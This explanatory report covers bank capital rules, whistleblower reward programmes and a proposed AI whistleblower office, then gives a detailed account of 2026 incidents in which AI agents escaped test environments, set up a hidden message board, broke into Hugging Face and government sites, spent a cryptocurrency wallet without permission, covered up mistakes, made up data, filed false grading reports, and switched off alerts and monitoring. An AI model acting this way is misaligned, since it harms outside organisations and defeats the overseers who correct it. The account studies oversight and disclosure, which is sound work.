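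The rule depends on when the bank admits its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital, but $5 million of its loans are worthless. Writing off a loss L reduces both capital and assets, so the ratio becomes (6 − L) ÷ (100 − L). If the bank wrote off all $5 million at once, the ratio would fall to 1.1 percent and the supervisor would have to prepare to close it. If it writes off $1 million a quarter, the supervisor sees this instead:

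| Quarter | Losses recognised so far | Reported capital ratio | What the rule calls the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 1 | $1 million | 5.1% | Well capitalised |
| 2 | $2 million | 4.1% | Adequately capitalised |
| 3 | $3 million | 3.1% | Undercapitalised |
| 4 | $4 million | 2.1% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 5 | $5 million | 1.1% | Critically undercapitalised |

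The bank was critically undercapitalised from the start, but the first compulsory measure takes effect only in the third quarter, and the countdown to closure starts only in the fifth. Until then, the bank can pay dividends or gamble like the lender in the earlier example. An examiner can shorten the delay by making the bank recognise its losses, but can also accept its figures and hold off without breaking any rule, because the bank reports enough capital.

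Regulators sometimes deliberately leave losses out of capital. Under the rules that applied to SVB, unrealised losses on bonds it might sell did not reduce its regulatory capital. The Federal Reserve calculates that the rules in force before 2019 would have cut that capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022. Neither set of rules counted losses on the bonds that SVB said it would hold until they matured. According to its annual report, the market value of those bonds was about $15 billion below their value in its accounts, a gap almost as large as the $15.5 billion of equity it reported. SVB therefore remained well capitalised under prompt corrective action until the week it failed, although anyone who read the notes to its accounts could see the loss.

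Such exemptions are meant to prevent temporary price falls from forcing banks to sell assets in a panic. But Bischof and colleagues found that when regulators shield capital from these losses, banks do less to cut dividends, reduce risk or raise new capital in response. The exemption weakens both the bank's reason to act and the supervisor's duty to intervene. Supervisors could still have acted against SVB before its capital ratio fell, because the law also lets them intervene at a bank that operates unsafely. But they would have had to judge for themselves whether SVB was unsafe, and prompt corrective action was supposed to spare them that judgment.

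## What makes insiders report to a regulator, and do rewards help?

An insider who reports a hidden danger can't assume that the regulator will act, and she may lose her job without changing anything. The SEC, for example, received its first complaint about Madoff more than sixteen years before he confessed.

### The insider's calculation

Economists treat the decision as a comparison of expected gains and losses. An employee reports a problem if:

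p × A + M > q × C

Here p is the chance that the regulator believes her and wins a penalty, A is the award she would then receive, q is the chance of retaliation, C is what she would lose from it, and M is how much a clear conscience is worth to her in money.

Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year and thinks there is an even chance that her employer will identify and dismiss her if she reports. If dismissed, she expects to spend a year out of work and then earn $50,000 less in each of the next four years, a total loss of $400,000. Her report could lead to a $10 million penalty, of which she would get 20 percent, but she thinks the chance of that is only 5 percent.

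| Situation | Expected award | Expected loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Award rises from 20 to 30 percent | $150,000 | $200,000 | −$50,000 |
| Regulator is twice as likely to act | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Retaliation is half as likely | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

In the starting case, the insider will report only if her conscience is worth more than $100,000 to her. Reporting is risky even when her expected gains equal her expected losses. If retaliation and success are independent, she has a 47.5 percent chance in the starting case of losing $400,000 and receiving nothing. Her salary would also stop at once, while an award usually takes years.

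Estimates of what whistleblowers lose and gain by reporting vary. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, traced the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that rewards people for exposing fraud against the government. They put the expected award at about $140,000. A 2019 version of their related study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, concluded that whistleblowers seemed adequately compensated and that their careers suffered less than earlier research had suggested. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large corporate frauds and found that most of the named employees who exposed them lost or had to change their jobs, but such famous cases probably overstate the usual harm.

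Money may not make up for the strain of reporting. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 26 people who had helped expose major health care frauds. According to Bankhead (2010), half of them reported stress-related health problems, and six divorced or had severe marital trouble. Their median award was $3 million, yet most felt the money had not been worth what they went through. Still, 22 of the 26 thought they had done something important. Their awards were far above the $140,000 average, presumably because that average includes people who won little or nothing.

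### The SEC's reward programme

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The Senate committee that drafted it wanted to pay people who risked "career suicide" by reporting, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026).

Anyone with information about a violation of securities law can take part in the SEC's whistleblower program, including people outside the company. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower qualifies for an award only if she comes forward before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. Her information must come from her own knowledge or analysis and lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. She can then apply for 10 to 30 percent of the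 money collected, which the SEC pays from a fund financed by offenders' penalties.

If the maximum award, 30 percent of the penalties collected, is unlikely to exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get all of it, provided that she helped enough and did nothing wrong. On $2 million of collected penalties, the full award would be $600,000. In larger cases, the SEC pays more for important information and continued help, and less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

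A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, but must identify herself before she is paid. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits actions that impede people from contacting the agency about a possible violation, such as threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agreement itself can violate the rule, even without a threat. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that it made witnesses sign in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting.

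In its latest reported fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives the number of tips the agency received and the number of cases it brought.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People rewarded | SEC enforcement actions |
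|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | over 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | about $158 million | 65 | 348 |

Dividing the awards by the tips would give a misleading chance of success, because this year's awards are mostly for tips from earlier years and because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025. Wang, writing for an outlet that supports whistleblowers, calculated that three people had received nearly 90 percent of the $88 million awarded by August 2026.

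The fall in enforcement matters more to a potential whistleblower than these swings in the totals, because a high maximum award is little incentive to someone who expects the agency to do nothing. The SEC brought fewer than half as many actions in 2026 as in 2023, and it can only pay an award if it brings a case, wins it and collects the money. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the agency's staff shrank by 17 percent in fiscal 2025. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

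### Private suits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, partly avoids this dependence on the agency by letting a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government out of money. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit.

The whistleblower files the complaint secretly and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to investigate before the defendant learns of the suit, and it often obtains years of extensions. If it takes over the case and wins, the whistleblower gets 15 to 25 percent of the money. If it declines, she can continue alone and get 25 to 30 percent if she wins, though the government can still ask the court to dismiss the suit.

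A company that has overcharged the government by $4 million may have to pay three times that, $12 million, plus penalties. The whistleblower would receive $1.8 million to $3 million of the $12 million if the department took over the case, and $3 million to $3.6 million if she won without it. But she would have to find a lawyer willing to finance the case, and the court normally unseals the complaint eventually, which makes her name public.

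Both programmes cover only certain kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who reports a dangerous AI model could earn an award only if the company had also deceived investors or cheated the government out of money.

### Do rewards produce useful reports?

The government pays for so much health care that employees who know of a fraud in the industry can often sue under the False Claims Act. In Dyck and colleagues' sample of corporate frauds, employees exposed 7 of the 17 cases in health care (41 percent) and 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 percent). The gap is large, but if employees had exposed three fewer health care cases, their share there would have been 24 percent. Health care may also differ in other ways; for instance, nurses and billing clerks may see evidence of fraud more often than employees in other industries do.

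Changes in the law provide a better test. A federal appeals court ruling binds only the states in its region, so it can make rewards more attractive there without changing them elsewhere. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used such rulings and found that better incentives led to more False Claims Act suits. The government also investigated for longer, took over a larger share of the suits and settled a larger share. Those shares should have fallen if most of the extra suits had been baseless.

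Rewards may also deter misconduct. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that Philip Berger and Heemin Lee concluded that the SEC's programme reduced accounting fraud. Nobody can observe fraud that managers decided not to commit, so such a study has to infer it from the accounts.

Other research shows that whistleblowers are useful but does not show that rewards help. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2017) found that regulators began proceedings sooner and penalties were higher when a whistleblower was involved. Insiders may have helped regulators recognize the misconduct sooner, but they may also be more likely to come forward in the clearest and most serious cases.

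In a separate study, one of the researchers, Jaron Wilde, looked at what companies did after employees accused them of financial misconduct. He used complaints to the Labor Department, which handles claims of retaliation but pays no bounty. Compared with similar firms, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. If employees complained when their company's conduct was at its worst, some of these companies might have improved anyway.

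### False and trivial tips

Rewards can attract people with nothing useful to report. The 2019 version of *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* found that only 30 percent of suits ended in a settlement, and Dey and colleagues acknowledged that this raised the concern that many allegations were meritless. But some of the other 70 percent may have involved true allegations that were hard to prove.

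Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators punished innocent and guilty firms alike, a firm would have less reason to obey the law, but a tip that the regulator correctly rejects has no such effect. Their argument is right about a firm's incentives but understates the burden on the regulator. True reports can sit unread while staff sort through false ones, and Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year.

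The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025, but it still has to read their tips. A lawsuit takes more effort and money than an online form, which gives people with weak evidence a reason not to sue. *Noise Reduction*, by Casey and Niblett, presents a formal model of how private suits can filter out poor information better than an agency-run programme. The expense could also deter someone who has good evidence but no savings.

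AI could make the problem worse by helping people write plausible complaints. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblower lawyers, AI was causing a surge of tips, some of which might lead to "compelling" cases. The surge does not yet appear in the SEC's annual total of tips, which fell slightly in 2026.

### Do rewards undermine internal reporting?

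Companies object that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem sooner. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform wants to limit False Claims Act awards to 10 percent for anyone who sues without first using the company's internal channels. Its *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would also cap any award at $15 million, which the institute says would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over twenty-five years.

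About half of the whistleblowers in the 2019 study by Dey and colleagues had reported internally before contacting the government. They were less likely to do so at firms with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Some employees therefore seem to have had good reason not to report internally. Requiring employees to report internally first would also warn dishonest managers while they could still destroy evidence.

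Good internal reporting channels seem to help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for many American companies. Firms whose employees used the hotlines more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them in the following years. Employees may use a hotline more when they trust their managers, and that trust, rather than the hotline, may explain the fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Even so, the result gives regulators reason to be wary of assuming that a company with few internal complaints is safe.

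The SEC encourages internal reporting but doesn't require it. It may raise an award for someone who used the company's own reporting system and lower it for someone who interfered with that system. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court gave employees a reason to contact the SEC first. It held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager must rely on other laws, some of them weaker. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling was partly responsible for that year's increase in tips.

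### Britain's case against rewards

In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. They had studied the American programmes and concluded that rewards helped only the few people whose information led to a successful case. They saw no evidence that rewards had brought regulators more or better information, and they expected a programme to be complicated and expensive to run. They also worried that some people would make malicious reports or lure others into an offence to report them, and that courts would doubt witnesses who stood to gain financially.

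The best reply to the point about evidence is the effect of the appeals-court rulings on False Claims Act suits. The British regulators were right that few people get paid, but a reward can also influence the many more people who hope for one. A court's doubts about a paid witness matter less if the regulator can check her claims against other sources, as the SEC could have done by asking for Madoff's trading records.

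The incentive to let a fraud grow is harder to remove. Suppose an employee could report now and receive 30 percent of a $5 million penalty, or $1.5 million. If waiting a year would double the penalty, the SEC would have to cut her share below 15 percent to make the delay unprofitable, and it may be unable to prove that she waited on purpose. The risk that a colleague will report first is probably a stronger deterrent.

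British policy has since moved some way towards rewards. The competition authority pays for information about cartels, and in 2025 the tax authority introduced a reward scheme modelled partly on American ones.

### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblower cases to learn what a whistleblower programme for the AI industry should offer. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours filling in 58 items from interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave a range where the sources were incomplete.

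At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third had a grudge. Money was a motive in 27 percent of cases, although only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent had gone outside it by their final report. Many had feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act.

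Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker think we can infer little from this about whistleblowers in general, because lists of famous whistleblowers omit those who stayed anonymous.

They identify Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC about Madoff, as the only person who might have acted for money alone, but he could not have earned a bounty for reporting the fraud he thought most likely. Motives are hard to establish even in a case as well documented as his.

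A more serious limitation is that all 30 people in the study reported, and Beri and Baker count them all as successes. If 87 percent of the colleagues who kept quiet had also felt moral qualms, conscience would not explain who spoke up. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who kept quiet but found too little to publish. Their case for rewards therefore depends mainly on other research, including a review of experiments that found payment makes people more likely to report. The same review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

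Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They want the office to pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties to exceed what a company gains by breaking the rules. They also want the law to forbid retaliation and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. The office should accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers. It needs enough staff to process tips, publicity and training so that employees know it exists, and public support from officials and industry leaders so that employees trust it. It could also advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks the law.

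The size of the penalties could decide whether an AI reward programme works. A whistleblower who received 30 percent of the maximum $1 million fine for one violation of California's SB 53 would get $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for a researcher at a leading developer. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, since the penalty must exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker suggest paying a higher percentage where penalties are low, but less than the whole penalty, since otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and share the profit.

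Anonymity may also protect employees at AI companies less than it protects those at a large bank. If only six people have seen a test result, the company can guess who reported it, even if the tip is anonymous. The office could reduce this risk by requesting a wide range of test records, so that the request does not reveal which result was reported.

An award based on a penalty would also pay nothing to an employee who reported a danger that her company had no legal duty to disclose. A regulator might value that report as much as one about a crime. To encourage such reports, the regulator would need to pay for useful information directly, or at least protect the people who provide it.

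## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

Most of what outsiders know about the AI incidents of 2026 came from the companies that caused them, often months later. Hugging Face, however, announced the worst incident before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Independent researchers revealed another incident that OpenAI had known about but not made public. As far as published accounts show, no regulator or employee first revealed any of the main incidents.

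The incidents mostly involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. During training or testing, the agents did things their developers had not authorised. In the table, "unknown" means the company statements and news reports used for the entry give no date.

| Event | First internal signs | Company aware | Affected party or government told | Public | Who revealed it |
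|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | April, in stored transcripts | 23–24 July | Two of the three, date unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents get onto the internet without permission, by 26 May | About 26 May | One team in late May; leaders unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents download hospital data from a government website, June | June, in the agent's written reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-October | OpenAI |
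| An OpenAI model makes an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, 26 June | 26 June, in the model's written reasoning | September | Unknown | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July about earlier activity | 20 July | Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July and of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Attack 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
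| Meta's models hack real systems during testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Meta |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with posts | Unknown | Before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents misuse US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents overstep on the websites of four Australian government bodies | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 September | Unknown | Unknown |
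| An OpenAI grading model tries to file false reports, 6 October | Unknown | By 16 October | Unknown | By 16 October | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts for secretly copying email, autumn | Unknown | By 18 November | Unknown | 18 November | OpenAI |

### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI provided the fullest chronology, describing its own mistakes while state officials were already investigating the company.

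OpenAI ran its agents in closed environments and gave them a shared server for fetching approved software. On 12 May an agent left a message on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unplanned message board. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server's software to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with this information.

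Hugging Face had already been involved in an incident on 26 May, when agents doing unrelated work found login credentials that its users had exposed online and used them to create material on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, but responders seem not to have discovered this until 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the server.

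This time OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. On 6 July it told JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about a flaw. Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July.

The staff who handled the June alert had identified the message board, and another team had seen it in May. But according to the August report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have believed on 7 July that they had fixed an ordinary security problem.

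Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt server came into use. They included a research model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and this model found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. Because the model had already learned this behaviour, repairing the server could not remove it.

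### How OpenAI found out about the attack

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to their tests. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents breaking into its own systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found OpenAI's server name and the storage account. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

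OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit by comparing records. Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI did not control, were comparable to the trading partners' valuations that contradicted JPMorgan's figures. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have traced it from the stored credentials, but probably with more difficulty.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI noticed the earlier escapes and investigated some of them without stopping the danger. It does not suggest that OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July and stayed silent. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an article by The Next Web, is more critical of OpenAI, stating that the company "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet. One team certainly knew, but it is harder to say whether the company as a whole did. That question matters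 in the lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could have ignored the signs only if someone there understood them. The decision on 27 June could count as either ignoring or missing them, because staff saw what the agents were doing but may not have seen what it could lead to.

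OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also claims that its current monitoring, which uses AI to check the agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had received an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which addresses this failure more directly than the monitoring does.

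### Incidents found by looking back

Anthropic did not notice its three break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its test records. It found them within a day, but nobody had looked before because Anthropic believed the test machines were offline. It made the break-ins public on 30 July.

OpenAI reviewed its own records and, by mid-October, had published a longer list of 19 incidents, the earliest from January. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 dated from May and June, and that OpenAI took months to find them or make them public. All four of the newest additions happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

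In one of the four incidents, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a test. In both cases, the written reasoning included doubts about whether to go ahead. An employee who read those passages would probably have recognised the problem, but OpenAI did not find the payment until September.

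Automated grading did not reliably detect misconduct. Forlini reports that the AI model grading the hospital-data task did not consistently treat the agent's conduct as a problem. On 6 October, another grading model tried to submit false reports of what it had found. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in September that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model and makes cheating more likely.

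These cases best fit the explanation that OpenAI had not noticed the misconduct, at least until August. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and no outsider has publicly confirmed the discovery dates. But the company had little to gain by inventing them, since they show that it left records of misconduct unread for months.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta, like Anthropic, reported that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Without knowing when Meta found out, nobody can tell whether it discovered the hacks late or announced them late. There is even less evidence about Google. An OpenAI spokesperson, responding to California's lawsuit, told CBS News that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge. That presumably includes Google, but the spokesperson was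 defending a competitor of Google and gave no incident, date or victim.

### The German wiki

The posts on a German wiki are the clearest case of a company not telling the public about an incident it knew of. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

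OpenAI said it had handled the two kinds of event differently. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it called the Hugging Face attack a security incident, which it had investigated with the victim and announced the day after connecting it to its own agents. It considered the wiki posts misalignment, the field's term for a model acting against its developer's intentions, and similar to other examples it had already published of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

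This explanation is coherent, and OpenAI had published related examples. But the classification let the company decide whether to disclose. An example in a technical document about a model also does little to help the owner of a website that the agents have filled with posts.

The word "hid" in the title of Collins (2026), *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, is stronger than the evidence supports. OpenAI kept the episode from the public, but nobody has shown that the company lied about it, withheld it from an official who asked, or broke a duty to report it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered such events, which would mean OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one.

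OpenAI responded to the researchers' report the next day by promising a framework for disclosing misalignment. On 16 September, it published the first six incidents under that framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In these incidents, models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission.

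### Government websites and the notices

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in ways it had not anticipated. These included two SEC sites and data from the Census Bureau. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI did not regard any of these actions as a breach. The company had evidently noticed and investigated them by then, but it is unknown how long that took. The agencies' own logs would be the natural check on OpenAI's description, because the agencies have more reason than OpenAI to be strict about what counts as a breach of their systems.

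By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four of them were Australian government bodies, including Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The notifications show that OpenAI knew about the problem but not how long it had known, so it could have discovered the problem late or stayed silent for a period.

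A notice also does not necessarily mean that an agent saw confidential data. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or had worked without ideal restrictions, which can be much less serious than a break-in. The Australian notices alone do not show that patients' records leaked. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. But it had not finished searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected the work to take months.

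Axios reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or safeguards. Its unnamed sources said that most of the results were not public and that the incidents had caused no known tangible harm. Mother Jones, which relayed the report, added that the companies deliberately allow such behaviour in internal safety tests, so many of the incidents may be tests working as planned. Outsiders cannot check how the companies separated the harmless cases from the rest.

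These totals of incidents and affected organisations are not directly comparable, because one incident can affect many organisations and the same organisation can be affected more than once. California's attorney general spoke in November of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI, about four times the number on the company's own page a month earlier. The difference could reflect new discoveries or a broader definition, so it does not by itself show that OpenAI had left anything out.

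### How long the delays lasted

The dates are enough to calculate the disclosure lag for a few incidents. The lag ends when a regulator learns of the problem, but the accounts rarely give that date. Regulators would have learned of it by the public announcement at the latest, so the announcement date gives the longest possible lag. Some lags are ranges because the company gave only a month instead of an exact date.

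| Incident | Event to company's awareness | Awareness to public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest break-in | 12 to 16 weeks | About 6 days |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet, 26 May | About 0 days for one team | Up to about 92 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Cryptocurrency payment, 26 June | 67 to 96 days | 12 to 45 days |

The 92-day period ends with OpenAI's August report, although the company had already published some information about similar behaviour. The whole process took at most ten days for the grading model's false reports. Neither interval is known for the German wiki.

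In the Anthropic case and the cryptocurrency case, the company took much longer to notice the incident than to announce it. A shorter reporting deadline would have changed little there, but a rule requiring the company to examine its test records might have saved months. In the May escapes, a team noticed almost at once, but the information stayed inside the company.

The choice of starting date can also change the result. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after it first connected its agents with the attack. Someone who thinks it should have reported the agents' escape from their test environment could count from 27 June or 5 July, which gives 24 or 16 days. Both would miss a 15-day deadline.

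OpenAI seems to have disclosed incidents faster during the autumn. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had not run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the event to a few weeks earlier. The company had extended its monitoring since the summer, so some of the improvement is probably real.

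But recent incidents will always appear to have short delays, because the ones that take longest to notice are not yet on the list. Suppose agents cause ten incidents every month, and the company discovers five within two weeks and the other five after four months. In mid-November, its list for October would contain only the first five, with an average delay of less than two weeks. The other five would not appear until February. A fair comparison would have to wait until OpenAI had searched the autumn's records as thoroughly as it searched the summer's.

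### The incidents nobody revealed

The known incidents exclude any that companies failed to notice or chose not to disclose. OpenAI accounts for most of the known cases partly because it has searched a lot of data and published many of the results. Its complaint that California had singled it out has some merit, because a developer that never looked would have fewer incidents to report. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor way to rank companies by safety.

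Incidents are also more likely to become known when they affect systems outside the developer. Hugging Face had its own security staff, and the wiki kept a public edit history. An agent that misbehaves only on its developer's computers leaves no such evidence with anyone else. California's lawsuit alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if the allegation is wrong, the extent would remain unknown until OpenAI finished its search.

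Agents may also interfere with the records. During the July incident, the agents involved obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. However, METR and Redwood found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack put less effort into avoiding people than into evading automated checks, which suggests that human reviewers could still have caught a good deal of their activity.

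Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Fortune reported that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, showed a substantial decline in how much that reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. The reasoning in the hospital and cryptocurrency cases was unusually explicit and included plainly worded questions about whether the models had permission. If later models' reasoning lacks such passages, a company could search its records diligently and still miss the same conduct.

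## What must AI developers report, and what escapes the duty?

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, although no American law clearly required it to tell anyone. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but state officials said the attack fell outside it. The European Union's rules are broader and probably applied.

### Who has to report, and to whom

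California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Such a company counts as "large" and has extra duties if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

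The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, for models deployed there. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta has not and must show compliance in another way.

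| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious harm to people, their rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
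| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
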